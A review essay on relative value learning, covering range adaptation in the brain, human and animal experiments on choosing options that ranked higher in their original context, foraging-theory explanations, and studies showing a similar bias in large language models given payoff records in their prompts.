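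Brain scans suggest that range adaptation occurs in people too. *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* describes a study in which participants chose between a fixed payment now and various payments later. The results were consistent with a steeper response to value when the delayed payments covered a narrower range. This response appeared in the ventral striatum and in parts of the prefrontal and cingulate cortex.

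### Can the brain undo the rescaling?

If the brain only compared the firing of two groups of adapted neurons, it would make strange choices when the range of offers changed. For example, suppose a monkey can get up to 2 drops of grape juice or up to 5 drops of apple juice. One drop of grape and 2.5 drops of apple would each produce half of the maximum firing, so the monkey would treat them as equal. If the largest offer of apple juice rose to 10 drops, it would take 5 drops of apple to produce half of the maximum, and the monkey would want twice as much apple juice in exchange for one drop of grape.

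In 220 sessions, Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, doubled or halved the range of amounts offered of one juice between two blocks of trials. They then measured how much of one juice the monkeys would trade for the other. Without any correction for neuronal adaptation, this exchange rate should have differed between the blocks by a factor of about two. The ratio between blocks was 1.006 on average, which is almost no change.

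So some later stage must correct for the range. Rustichini and colleagues propose that this correction happens at the connections between neurons. When the range of apple juice doubles, each drop produces half as much extra firing. If the connections carrying this signal become twice as strong, the next neurons receive the same input per drop as before. *Rational Attention and Adaptive Coding* suggests that Hebbian learning, in which connections change depending on how the neurons they join fire together, could make this adjustment.

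In a 2020 experiment that fits this proposal, weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex while two juices were on offer made monkeys more likely to choose the juice with the larger range. The correction would explain this because it makes each extra spike count for more for that juice. If the brain compared raw firing rates instead, adding the same number of spikes for each juice should not change the choice.

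Rescaled firing therefore need not produce wrong choices, but the brain can correct for the rescaling only if it keeps track of the scale. That was much easier for these monkeys, because they chose between the same two juices throughout and kept tasting them. In the critical test, a person choosing between B and C has to use signals learned in two separate contexts, often without new feedback.

In the task with 10-point and 1-point wins, full rescaling makes B worth 0.25 and C worth 0.75. Multiplying each by the largest win in its old context, 10 points for B and 1 point for C, recovers the true values of 2.5 and 0.75, so B comes out ahead. Subtracting a reference point is just as easy to reverse. In the 90/60/40/10 example, adding the averages of 0.75 and 0.25 back to −0.15 and +0.15 gives 0.60 and 0.40. If the brain has lost the old largest wins or averages, or applies one common scale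 to the new pair, C comes out ahead. People chose C two thirds of the time in the 11-country study, so if their neurons did rescale the points, the rescaling was at best partly reversed.

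## When does the preference weaken or disappear?

The preference weakens when people learn about options expecting to compare them across contexts, or when researchers keep asking them how much the options pay. New feedback can undo it in about ten trials, but without feedback it tends to last.

### Expecting to compare across pairs

In *Human value learning and representation reflect rational adaptation to task demands*, Juechems, Altun and colleagues (2022) asked people to advise a manufacturer on which replicas of antiques or vintage cars to make. Participants learned about six items in three fixed pairs, clicking on each item as often as they liked to see what it had sold for. Then they chose between items without feedback. One group chose only within the pairs it had studied. For the other group, 12 of the 18 choices were between items from different pairs.

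Both groups then studied six new items in the same way. The pairs had average prices of 250 and 280, 300 and 330, and 320 and 390. The 280 item, the better of the lowest-priced pair, corresponds to option C. The 300 and 320 items, each the worse of a higher-priced pair, correspond to option B.

In a surprise test at the end, the group that had only chosen within pairs preferred the 280 item to both of the more valuable ones, while the mixed group slightly preferred the more valuable ones. The difference between the groups was clear for the 320 item (p = 0.003) and borderline for the 300 item (p = 0.055). Over all possible pairs, the mixed group chose correctly about 11 percentage points more often. The analysis included only 46 people, so the true difference could be anywhere from 3 to 20 points.

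Participants also priced each item with a slider. Juechems and colleagues measured how far apart each person priced every two items, and compared these distances with different models' predictions. For example, a relative code places the 280 item near the 330 item, because both were the better of their pairs, while an absolute code places it closer to the 300 item. The mixed group's prices fitted the absolute code better. In the other group neither code fitted consistently better, so we can't conclude that those people learned purely relative values.

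A second experiment, with 224 people online, replaced prices with the chance that an item would sell. This time everyone saw each pair 20 times with full feedback. The mixed group again chose better, but the reported statistics imply an advantage of only about 4 percentage points across all pairs. The advantage was about 14 points on the pairs where absolute values and divisive normalisation predict opposite choices. The researchers excluded 36% of those who finished, mostly for not learning the original pairs, but the results held when these people were included.

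Expectation may not be the only cause. The mixed group also made mixed choices among the second set of items before the surprise test. In the online experiment, some of those choices came halfway through learning, so people could discover which comparisons they found hard and then watch those items more closely. That would still be an adjustment to the task, but it would not depend on an expectation carried over from the first set.

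Juechems and colleagues suggest that one adjustable formula could cover both kinds of learning:

value = V / [1 + W(V + V′)]

V is what the item pays, V′ is what its partner pays, and W runs from 0 for absolute values to 1 for relative ones. In the 90/60/40/10 example, C overtakes B when W passes two thirds. With prices in the hundreds, the 280 item overtakes the 300 item when W is only about 0.001, so the same W can have very different effects in different tasks. The formula describes only the values people end up with, and the experiments were not designed to show how people form them.

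### Asking about amounts instead of feelings

The preference can also weaken when people pay attention to how much each option pays. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* describes an experiment by Hayes and Wedell (2023) in which people periodically rated the options during learning. Some rated how they felt about an option, and others rated how much they expected it to pay. Context had less influence on the choices of those who rated the pay in the transfer test. The question gave them no new information about the options, so presumably they could already keep track of the amounts.

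Announcing a test doesn't seem to be enough to remove the preference. Before learning began, Touchard and Hayes told their students that they would later use what they had learned to win candy, but not that the pairs would be mixed. The students still chose options that had paid relatively well over options that paid more. The study had no group without the announcement, so the announcement may have weakened the preference a little.

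Instructions may also have affected the results of the forced-sampling experiments. Touchard and Hayes found little support for an explanation based on gaze, but the University of Hamburg's *New publication in Nature Communications* reports that a model in which gaze duration changes an option's absolute value predicted context effects in 105 people.

### Did the preference fade over four choices?

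In *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, options A and C both paid 64 points on average. A was paired with an option that paid 54 and C with one that paid 44, so C had the larger advantage over its partner. Thirty-five people learned with partial feedback and 42 with full feedback. They then chose between A and C four times, without feedback.

About two thirds of each group chose C the first time. Over all four choices, the preference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.083 with partial feedback and 0.063 with full), but this doesn't necessarily mean that it faded.

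The published proportions correspond to about 23 of 35 people and 28 of 42. An exact two-sided test of those counts gives p-values of about 0.09 and 0.04, rather than the published 0.04 and 0.01. By this test, the first choices are not much stronger evidence than all four together, and the preference may have stayed roughly the same.

The same paper proposes a model in which a relative preference can be temporary. It uses the outcome of the chosen option to update both options, in opposite directions:

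Q_chosen ← Q_chosen + α₁(r − Q_chosen)

Q_unchosen ← Q_unchosen − α₂(r − Q_chosen)

A good result for one option therefore counts against the other, even if the learner never sees what the other would have paid. When α₂ is smaller than α₁, the estimates are distorted at first but eventually approach the true averages, as long as the learner keeps trying both options, whereas when the two rates are equal, the estimates stay distorted.

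The size of that permanent distortion depends heavily on how often the learner picks each option. If both estimates in each pair start at zero and the learner picks the better option 76% of the time, C ends up only 2.4 points above A. If the learner picks C 82% of the time and A 70%, because C's pair is easier, the gap grows to 16 points. In the experiment, people who had chosen C more often tended to prefer it later, but this trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.054 and 0.12), and some preference for C remained after the researchers accounted for how often people had chosen it.

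The model can't explain a preference that fades during the test, because its estimates change only when an outcome occurs. The version that best fitted people's choices, which has equal rates, predicts no fading at all.

### Compared with what is on the screen, or with the past?

A and D are absent when B meets C in the critical test, so their influence on the choice must come from past learning. Options on the screen could also influence a choice. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025) separated these two influences in *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*. In each of 48 short blocks, people learned the values of three coloured coins, which appeared one at a time, each with a cloud of dots showing its value. The best coin was worth 50 or 55 dots, the second-best was worth 5 fewer, and the third was worth 18 in some blocks and 40 in others.

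Even before making any choices, people valued a coin less if they had learned about it alongside a more valuable one. When they estimated each coin's value with a slider, they gave both of the better coins lower values if the third coin was worth 40 than if it was worth 18. This happened among 30 people in the laboratory and again among 68 online.

People then made 24 choices per block, half among all three coins and half between two. How often they chose the best coin over the second-best did not detectably depend on whether the third was on the screen. The third coin's value affected some people's choices between the other two, in one direction or the other, and people who showed such an effect when the coin was present nearly always showed it when the coin was absent (correlations of 0.90 and 0.92). So people seem to compare the coins while learning about them, and the values they remember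 continue to reflect that comparison.

Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos explain this with a model in which people repeatedly compare remembered coins two at a time and value each coin by how often it wins. With 40 comparisons per pair, as in one of their simulations, the model's formula gives the 50-dot coin about 56 wins in its 80 comparisons when the third coin is worth 18, but only 47 when it is worth 40. The model described more people than competing models did. It would also predict a preference for C over B if people compared each option mainly with its old partner, since C usually beats D and B usually loses to A.

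Participants in this study never chose between coins from different blocks, so it didn't directly test the preference for C. Removing one coin from the screen may have made no difference because three coins are easy to remember. Still, the result suggests that putting D back beside C when people choose would do little to correct the error.

### How fast does new feedback correct it?

Continued feedback corrects the preference faster when the learner sees the outcomes of both options (full feedback) than when it sees only the outcome of its choice (partial feedback). With full feedback, the relative learner in the 90/60/40/10 example needs about nine trials when α = 0.1, as calculated earlier. With partial feedback, it needs about 50, assuming that it now records the actual rewards, β is 5 and its estimates follow their average course. At first it picks C more than 80% of the time, so it rarely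 finds out how good B is. For the first few trials, the gap between its estimates of C and B widens, because C also pays more than the learner had stored.

People lose the preference more quickly. In parallel experiments where the test gave partial feedback, people's preference for C was nearly gone when averaged over the whole test, but rats' was not. People may have learned faster from an unfamiliar pair, or remembered some of what B had paid. When the options paid equally, Klein and colleagues' participants took up to ten trials to become nearly indifferent.

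An ordinary learning model does not change its values without feedback, so it predicts that the preference will persist when feedback stops. Most of the evidence fits this. The students Touchard and Hayes tested made their errors in a test of 112 choices without feedback, 24 of which were between the better symbol of a poorer pair and the worse symbol of a richer pair. In the 11-country study, the preference for C was strong over 30 such choices in a row.

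| What changed | Study | Preference for the option that had ranked higher or stood further above its partner |
|---|---|---|
| People had practised choosing across pairs | Juechems and colleagues | Shrank, and slightly reversed in the price experiment |
| People rated expected pay rather than feelings | Hayes and Wedell | Shrank |
| People saw options one at a time, with different instructions | Ferguson, Soukupova and colleagues | Disappeared when B paid clearly more, but remained when pay was equal |
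| Full feedback or blocked trials made learning easier | Bavard and colleagues (2021) | Tended to grow |
| People saw the rich pair 50 times and the poor pair 30 times | Wagner and colleagues | Reversed |
| The test gave feedback | Klein and colleagues; Ferguson, Soukupova and colleagues | Shrank quickly in people, slowly or not at all in rats |
| The test gave no feedback | Touchard and Hayes | Remained on average over a long test |

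### Is it all adjustment to what the task demands?

Juechems and colleagues argue that people learn whatever kind of value they expect to need. Knowing the better option in each pair is enough if the pairs never change, but people need to know what each option pays if the pairs will be mixed. This explains their own results well and fits several others. When people have to rate the expected pay, the amounts become part of the task. With forced sampling, people make fewer choices between options while they learn, so they have less reason to learn only which option in each pair is better.

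Molinaro and Collins note that their goal model could capture both the expectation result and the attention result by changing one number, the weight on reaching the goal. But that weight could change for many reasons. A person might give the points more weight because they expect to need them, because a question drew attention to them, or because they found the first test hard and tried harder afterwards.

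The best evidence against the demand account comes from Klein and colleagues' third experiment. People on average preferred the lower-paying symbol even though all eight rounds ended with the same kind of test. A defender of the account could answer that these people had little need to prepare, since the test lasted only ten trials and they could learn what they needed from its feedback. By contrast, Juechems and colleagues' mixed group got no feedback on its choices, so it had to rely on what it had already learned.

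Other results need a different explanation. Wagner and colleagues reversed the preference by showing one pair more often, which points to practice or accumulated reward. People who learned by forced sampling still preferred C when B paid the same. They lost nothing by preferring C, but an account based on what people need to know does not explain why they weren't indifferent.

A cleaner test of expectation would let one group practise choosing across pairs with the first set of items only. Both groups would then learn a second set and take the surprise test without making any choices in between. If the practised group still chose better, it could not be because they had already made hard comparisons among the new items. Giving half of each group feedback during the final test, and telling them about it in advance, would show whether people prepare less when they know they can correct their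 mistakes later.

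## Is it useful to learn relative values?

Learning relative values can be useful when the options in a context are hard to tell apart, or when a learner encounters options one at a time and must decide whether to take each one. The benefit shrinks as options from different contexts appear together more often, and researchers know little about how often that happens in nature.

### A finer scale for a smaller range

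A brain has a limited number of neurons, and each can fire only so fast. *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* outlines the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that nervous systems make the most of this capacity by exploiting regularities in what they encounter. For example, neurons in the retina adjust so that their full range of firing covers the brightness levels around them (*Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts*). The evidence for such coding is extensive for the senses but less complete for decisions.

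Juechems and colleagues apply the idea to an animal that feeds in patches worth 5, 6, 20 and 21. The two poor patches are D and C, and the two rich ones are B and A. Suppose that the brain represents value with a signal between 0 and 1, that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects each signal, and that the animal picks the patch with the stronger signal. How well it can tell 5 from 6 then depends on how much else the scale has to cover:

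| Values the scale covers | Difference in signal between 5 and 6 | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0.01 | 53% |
| 0 to 25 | 0.04 | 61% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.10 | 76% |
| 5 to 6 | 1.00 | nearly 100% |

If the animal also uses a separate scale for the rich patches, it can tell 20 from 21 equally well. But B is at the bottom of its scale and produces a signal of 0, while C is at the top of its own and produces a signal of 1, so the animal picks C over B and gets 14 fewer units of food.

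Within a context, a learner with separate scales gains only about 0.4 units per choice over one with a single scale from 0 to 25, because a mistake there loses 1 unit. The learner with separate scales earns less overall if more than about one choice in 37 is between B and C. If all four mixed pairs are equally common, that learner earns less once they make up more than about one choice in 20. These limits would be higher if the contexts differed less, because choosing C would then lose less.

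Efficient coding explains why neurons might rescale values, but not why a brain would lose the scales it needs to undo the rescaling. Rustichini and colleagues judge a code by how much reward it helps the animal get, and by that standard a precise signal helps little if the animal then compares it with a signal on a different scale. Remembering the scales might take resources, but to explain losing them as efficient, someone would need to show that the resources saved outweigh the reward lost through mistakes.

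### Taking or leaving what turns up

A starling foraging for grubs in short grass usually finds signs of one prey item at a time, and has to decide whether to dig or walk on. Freidin and Kacelnik (2011), in *Rational Choice, Context Dependence, and the Value of Information in European Starlings*, argue that this decision requires something like a relative value, because digging is worthwhile only if the bird couldn't do better by spending the time searching.

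An experiment tested the idea with eight starlings and four options, each of which gave two food pellets after a different delay. Options A and B appeared in one context, C and D in another. A bird searched by pecking a flashing light, and an option appeared after about two seconds. On some trials the bird could also peck a second key to reject the option and go straight to the next trial.

The best strategy is to take only A in the rich context and only C in the poor one. This earns about 0.29 pellets per second in the rich context and 0.12 in the poor one. Multiplying these rates by an option's delay gives the number of pellets the bird could have earned in the same time:

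| Option | Delay | Pellets from the option | Pellets the time could have earned | Gain from taking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 s | 2 | 0.86 | +1.14 |
| B | 8 s | 2 | 2.29 | −0.29 |
| C | 13 s | 2 | 1.53 | +0.47 |
| D | 35 s | 2 | 4.12 | −2.12 |

So a bird should skip B and take C, even though B is faster. Freidin and Kacelnik calculated that a bird following this strategy would gain 17% more on average than one that took everything. Like the reference-point model, the calculation subtracts what the context offers. Subtracting this goes wrong only when B and C appear together. Both options are then in the same place at the same time, so each second of waiting is an equal loss whichever the bird picks. B is therefore better, but a bird that relies on the gains it learned earlier will pick C.

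Freidin and Kacelnik varied whether the colour of the flashing light showed the birds which context they were in. When the light was informative, the birds rejected B more often (p = 0.049) and accepted C more often (p = 0.017), as they should. But the informative light also made them worse at choosing between B and C. They preferred B when the light was uninformative and had no reliable preference when it was informative, a significant difference between the conditions (p = 0.025).

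Knowing the context therefore helped with one kind of decision and hurt the other. The effects on B were not very strong, and the sample was small, but the foraging argument predicts all three effects. The birds' pecking also showed that they knew equally well in both conditions that B was faster than C. They could have used the delays to choose between B and C, and the background to decide what to skip. The argument explains why starlings need relative values, but not why they rely on them when the delays would be a better guide. Freidin and Kacelnik's explanation is that starlings rarely face two prey items at once.

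### Will good conditions return?

Animals also respond to how the present compares with the past. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* describes a 1928 experiment in which rats in a maze got bran mash and then sunflower seeds, which they liked less. After the switch, they ran more slowly than rats that had only ever had seeds. Researchers call this a negative contrast effect. In a positive contrast effect, animals whose conditions improve work harder than animals that have always had the better conditions.

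McNamara, Fawcett and Houston published a model in 2013 in which both effects are good responses to an uncertain world. *Why animals compare the present with the past* (2013), a summary from the University of Bristol, explains the reasoning. An animal used to rich conditions treats a bad spell as temporary and saves its energy until things improve. An animal used to poor conditions expects them to last, so it can't rest.

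*The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues) describes models in which conditions switch at random between rich and poor, and the animal has to learn from experience how likely each switch is.

In an invented example, there are two kinds of world. In a mostly good one, a rich day has a 10% chance of being followed by a poor day, and a poor day has a 50% chance of being followed by a rich one. In a mostly bad world, these chances are the other way round. An animal that starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely, and learns only from whether conditions change from one day to the next, should reach these conclusions:

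| What the animal has experienced | Chance that the world is mostly good | Chance that tomorrow is rich |
|---|---|---|
| Six rich days, then one poor day | 79% | 42% |
| Seven poor days | 3% | 11% |
| Six rich days, then six poor days | 17% | 17% |

The first two animals face the same poor day, but the first has much more reason to wait. The third row shows that the first animal's optimism should fade if the poor days continue.

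The evidence for positive contrast is weaker than for negative contrast. *Positive and negative incentive contrasts lead to relative value perception in ants* notes that positive effects have often been hard to find, perhaps because animals already work almost as hard as they can for a large reward, or because they distrust unfamiliar food. Berger-Tal, Embar and colleagues (2014) found an apparent positive effect in gerbils, described in *Past experiences and future expectations generate context-dependent costs of foraging*. They gave the gerbils four trays of seeds, cut the food in three of them for three nights, and then restored it. The gerbils harvested about 2.5 grams a night before the cut and 4.7 grams after the food was restored. However, the study had no group whose food stayed constant, so some of the increase may have come from growing familiarity with the trays. The gerbils also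 showed no negative contrast during the poor nights.

McNamara and colleagues' model is about how hard an animal should work for whatever is available now. It doesn't directly predict that an animal will prefer C to B, and this preference doesn't always occur in the same species as contrast effects between past and present rewards. Pigeons preferred C in Belke's experiment, but Fawcett and colleagues list them among the animals in which researchers have found no such contrast effects.

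Fawcett and colleagues describe other simulations that come closer to explaining a preference, this time for food that an animal learned about when hungry. Suppose conditions change slowly, the best food differs between good and bad times, and animals can't directly perceive whether times are good or bad. Hunger is then a clue that times are bad. Animals benefit from learning more from food when hungry, because choosing correctly matters most in bad times.

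### Agents that are hard to satisfy

Comparison may also help a learner discover better options. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested this by giving simulated agents an internal reward with three parts:

internal reward = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r and Q are the reward and the learned value, as before, and ρ is an aspiration level. The weights set how much the internal reward depends on the reward itself, on beating the agent's expectations and on reaching its aspiration. The agents learned from the internal reward, but Dubey and colleagues scored them only on the actual rewards they collected.

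In the main experiments, agents searched a grid of 49 squares for food worth 1 point per visit. The table shows the average scores of the best agent of each type:

| Task | Reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, and the agent can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Each meal sends the agent to a random square | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
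| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The aspiration level helped because it made agents explore. An ordinary agent that has found no food values every empty square at zero, whether or not it has been there, so it wanders at random. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 receives −0.95 on an empty square. Squares it hasn't tried still have a value of zero, so it prefers those.

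Comparison also helped when the food moved. The ordinary agent's value for the food square included the future rewards it expected and could rise to 100. This agent took a long time to unlearn that value once the food was gone. The agent with an aspiration of 0.95 valued the same square at no more than about 5 and soon left.

These advantages depended on the task. When ten slot machines paid almost the same, agents with a fixed aspiration did no better than ordinary ones (4,786 points against 4,792). When the machines' payoffs drifted constantly, agents with a fixed aspiration did worse than agents without one (30,880 against 32,220), although agents whose aspiration kept rising did better than both. On a larger grid, where food was harder to reach, aspiration could make agents avoid the food. In one version, each meal sent the agent back to a starting square that it had learned to give a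 low value, and it learned to take three steps to reach food that was one step away. Adding expectation to the internal reward prevented this.

The aspiration also had to suit the environment. If it was too high, every square seemed bad, and if it was below zero, even empty squares could seem good enough that the agent never found the food. The best level for agents that used only aspiration ranged from 0.9 in one grid task to 0.001 in another. Dubey and colleagues found these levels by trying many values, whereas an animal would have to learn or inherit them. Comparison was not the best way to explore either. In a task with ten clearly different slot machines, agents with a fixed aspiration scored 4,649 and ordinary agents scored 4,384, but a standard exploration method scored 4,876.

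More importantly, this kind of comparison wouldn't produce the preference for C. The aspiration level is the same for every option, so subtracting it leaves B above C. The expectation term shrinks all the settled values by the same proportion, which doesn't change their order either. With slot machines, an aspiration level is a form of optimism, because an agent that starts with estimates of zero and subtracts 3.5 from every reward makes the same choices as one that starts with estimates of 3.5 and subtracts nothing. An agent would prefer C only if its aspiration level were higher in the rich context than in the poor one. The simulations show that being hard to satisfy can help a learner, but not that having a separate standard for each context does.

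### How rare are mixed choices?

Freidin and Kacelnik acknowledge that nobody had been able to measure how often wild animals of any species face one option at a time and how often they face several. Their conclusion that learning relative values is useful overall therefore rests partly on an assumption.

Their experiment does allow a rough estimate of how rare mixed choices would need to be. If the four options turn up equally often, a starling that skips B and D gains about 0.6 pellets per encounter over one that takes everything. Choosing C over B wastes five seconds, in which the bird could have earned about one pellet. A bird that always made this mistake would still get more food overall if up to about a third of its decisions were between B and C. The efficiency argument held only if such choices were no more than one in 37, so the foraging argument is more convincing even without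 good field data.

Some learners may also avoid many of the bad choices that relative values can lead to. Bumblebees that could move between patches within minutes ranked all the flowers together, and people learn values that are closer to absolute when they expect to need them.

Fawcett and colleagues warn that showing how a bias could be useful doesn't rule out other explanations, and that evolutionary models should make new predictions. They expect many biases to be strongest in species whose food supply fluctuates a lot, such as fruit and nectar eaters, and weaker in grazing animals. The known evidence on contrast effects doesn't clearly fit this prediction. Bees show them, but so do sheep, according to *A reappraisal of successive negative contrast in two populations of domestic dogs*. Chickens apparently don't show them. In *Effect of reward downshift on the behaviour and physiology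 of chickens*, hens ate less when their food got worse, but no less than hens that had always had the worse food. These studies used different methods, so comparing them can't establish how the strength of the effect varies between species. Fawcett and colleagues suggest a more direct test in which groups of the same species are exposed to conditions that change at different rates, to see whether they develop different biases.

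### Is choosing C irrational?

In standard economic theory, choices should be consistent and earn as much as possible, so choosing C when B pays more is a mistake. Biologists often ask instead whether an animal's decision rule suits the environment in which the animal evolved. Fawcett and colleagues call this ecological rationality. Choosing C can be a mistake even if it results from a rule that suits that environment, because the animal uses the same rule for thousands of choices.

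An option's rank within its pair can be a good guide to its value. If all four payoffs are drawn at random from the same distribution, the better option of one pair beats the worse option of the other five times out of six. It loses only when both options in its own pair are worse than both options in the other, which is the arrangement experimenters choose for the critical test. Someone who remembers only that C was the better symbol in its pair and B the worse in its pair is therefore making a sensible guess in choosing C over B.

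The guess is much less sensible if some contexts are richer than others. If payoffs range evenly from 0 to 10 in the poor context and from 5 to 15 in the rich one, C is better than B only about a third of the time. This makes it hard to defend the preference on both grounds, because the foraging argument matters most when contexts differ a lot in richness, which is when rank is a poor guide across contexts.

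Whether relative values are useful also depends on what the learner remembers. In the 11-country study, a person who had forgotten the points had some reason to choose C, but one who remembered them gained nothing by choosing it and lost an average of 1.75 points each time. The starlings knew that B was faster, so they lost time when they failed to prefer it, even if the rule behind the choice serves them well elsewhere.

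## Do artificial learning agents show the same bias?

Some artificial agents show the bias. A simple agent shows it if its designer makes it store relative values. Several language models from 2023 and 2024 also showed it, although nobody had built it in. No published study appears to have run the critical test on models from 2025 or 2026.

Whether a simple agent shows the bias depends on the update rule its designer chooses. An agent that uses the ordinary delta rule will usually prefer B to C if it has enough experience of every option. If it centres or rescales rewards within each context before storing them, it can prefer C. Comparing the rewards from every option with a single standard, as in the simulations by Dubey and colleagues, doesn't have this effect.

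Large language models are harder to predict because their designers don't choose a rule for valuing slot machines. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model can still learn about slot machines through in-context learning, which means using information in its prompt, the text it receives before answering. Here, that information is a record of past payoffs. In-context learning doesn't change the model's internal settings, so only an experiment can show what kind of value the model gets from the record.

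### Slot machines described in words

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, turned a human experiment into text. Eight slot machines came in four pairs, which paid averages of 15 and 18 dollars, 21 and 24, 27 and 30, and 33 and 36. Each pair appeared five times. Before every choice, the model received a prompt with instructions to win as much money as possible and a list of what both machines had paid in each earlier round. It had to name a machine without explaining why. In the transfer test, it chose once from every possible pair of machines, with the full record still in the prompt.

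The researchers ran the experiment 30 times with each of four models. By the fifth time a pair appeared, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better machine 99% of the time and Llama-2-70B chose it 82% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo (71%) and Llama-2-13B (58%) learned less well, so the researchers left them out of the transfer analysis.

Six of the new pairs were critical tests, in which the worse machine of a richer pair (B) met the better machine of a poorer one (C). The table shows how often the models chose B, averaged over pairs with the same difference in pay:

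| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, B pays $3 / $9 / $15 more | Llama-2-70B, B pays $3 / $9 / $15 more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14% / 69% / 90% | 50% / 60% / 87% |
| Rate your feelings first | 26% / 70% / 100% | 60% / 77% / 100% |
| Estimate the winnings first | 92% / 95% / 100% | 84% / 97% / 97% |
| Record compares the two payoffs | 3% / 23% / 63% | 13% / 17% / 20% |
| Record lists each payoff separately | 82% / 100% / 100% | 49% / 70% / 87% |

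With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 Turbo chose the worse machine about six times in seven when the difference was 3 dollars, but rarely when it was 15 dollars. Llama-2-70B chose almost at random when the difference was small. In Hayes and Wedell's experiment, people chose the worse machine even when the difference was 15 dollars.

The mistake became much more common when each line of the record also stated how many dollars more or less one machine had paid than the other. The models could have worked out these differences by subtraction, yet Llama-2-70B chose the 18-dollar machine over the 33-dollar one in 24 of 30 runs.

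Asking the models to estimate each machine's winnings before choosing nearly removed the mistake, while a similar request had only reduced it in people. Asking the models to rate their feelings before choosing helped much less, so the benefit probably came from the estimates rather than from writing something first.

### Five tasks and four models

In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), the same researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B on five tasks from human studies. Each model did each task 30 times with a neutral record of the payoffs and 30 times with a record that compared them. The comparisons raised accuracy from 75% to 82% in the learning phase but lowered it from 77% to 73% in the transfer test. People had shown a similar trade-off with full feedback and blocked trials.

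To measure the bias, the researchers counted how often a model chose the option with the higher relative value, and compared this with an ideal agent that always takes the better-paying option. In the 90/60/40/10 example, relative values differ in four pairs. The ideal agent follows them in three and takes B over C in the fourth, so it scores 75%. A model can exceed that score only by choosing C over B some of the time. The excess therefore gives a minimum for how often the models made the mistake:

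minimum = (model's score − ideal score) / (1 − ideal score)

| Task | Ideal score | Score, neutral / comparing record | Minimum share of mistakes, neutral / comparing record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses of 1 euro or 10 cents | 63% | 64% / 78% | 5% / 40% |
| Payoffs on 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of trials | 75% | 74% / 79% | 0% / 15% |
| The dollar task described above | 63% | 72% / 93% | 26% / 80% |
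| Pairs where one machine usually paid more | 50% | 58% / 72% | 15% / 44% |

With comparisons, the scores were reliably above the ideal in all four tasks, but with the neutral record they were reliably above it only in the last two. The fifth task contained no critical tests.

In the last task, an option had a higher "relative value" if it paid more than the alternative in most comparisons. For example, one machine paid 27 dollars four times in five and 12 dollars otherwise, while the other always paid 26. The first machine usually paid more, but its average was only 24 dollars. The models tended to favour the option that usually paid more, as people do.

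In *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, the journal version of the study, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) report that GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest bias overall, and suggest that the bias may grow with a model's ability, up to a point. But their measure makes good learners look more biased, because random mistakes on easy pairs lower the bias score. In the dollar task, a model that gets every easy pair right and chooses C in 20% of critical tests scores 70%, while a model that gets 80% of the easy pairs right and chooses C in 40% of critical tests scores 65%.

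GPT-4 Turbo's bias was real, however. In an extra test, it learned only the two poorest pairs of the dollar task and then had to choose between the 21-dollar machine and the 18-dollar one. It chose the 21-dollar machine in 1 of 57 runs.

### What kind of learner do the choices resemble?

Hayes and colleagues fitted learning models to the choices, using much the same mixture of absolute and relative scores that Hayes and Touchard later applied to people. Models that gave some weight to the relative score fitted best in most cases, but not in the 90/60/40/10 task. That weight averaged 0.11 with the neutral record and 0.26 with comparisons.

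These weights are large enough to reverse choices in the dollar task. Payoffs there ran from about 12 to 39 dollars, so an advantage of 3 dollars adds only 3/27, or 0.11, on the absolute scale, while beating the other machine adds a full point on the relative scale. The learner prefers C to a machine that pays 3 dollars more once the relative weight passes 0.10. The weight must exceed 0.25 if the difference is 9 dollars, and 0.36 if it is 15.

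The fits also suggest an explanation that doesn't require relative values. The language models behaved as if they learned more from outcomes that confirmed their choices than from outcomes that contradicted them. An outcome confirms a choice if the chosen option gives a reward or the other option gives a disappointing result. With the neutral record, the learning rate averaged 0.49 for confirming outcomes and 0.16 for contradicting ones.

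Suppose that a learner with these rates stores absolute values, gets full feedback and always picks A and C. For C, which pays on 40% of trials, the rewards count about three times as much as the failures. For B, which pays on 60%, the failures count about three times as much. The estimates settle on average at:

C = (0.4 × 0.49) / (0.4 × 0.49 + 0.6 × 0.16) = 0.67

B = (0.6 × 0.16) / (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.49) = 0.33

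This learner prefers C to B. Researchers have found the same kind of confirmation bias in people, so it may contribute to their preference for C when every reward is the same size. In the other tasks, Hayes and colleagues found that absolute values with separate learning rates reproduced only part of the language models' bias.

### How can a model be wrong with the whole record in its prompt?

A model can use information badly even when it is in the prompt. To choose correctly between B and C in the dollar task, a model has to find five payoffs for each machine, scattered over 20 lines, and compare the averages. Finding that C beat its partner and B lost to its partner is much easier, because each line shows the two payoffs side by side. The models may therefore have picked up which machines won and lost without working out what each one paid.

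This explanation is an inference, but the prompt experiments fit it. GPT-4 Turbo mostly chose correctly when every payoff had its own line, but separate lines made little difference to Llama-2-70B, so the layout can't be the whole explanation. Both models mostly chose correctly when they first had to write down estimates.

The experiments also narrow down the possible causes. In the dollar task, Hayes and colleagues did not tell the models their earlier choices, and the models treated every prompt as a new conversation, so repeating familiar choices can't explain the results. The researchers also rule out an internal reward for reaching a goal, arguing that language models have no goals of their own. That conclusion is less certain because it rests on an assumption about the models, and the prompt did give them a goal.

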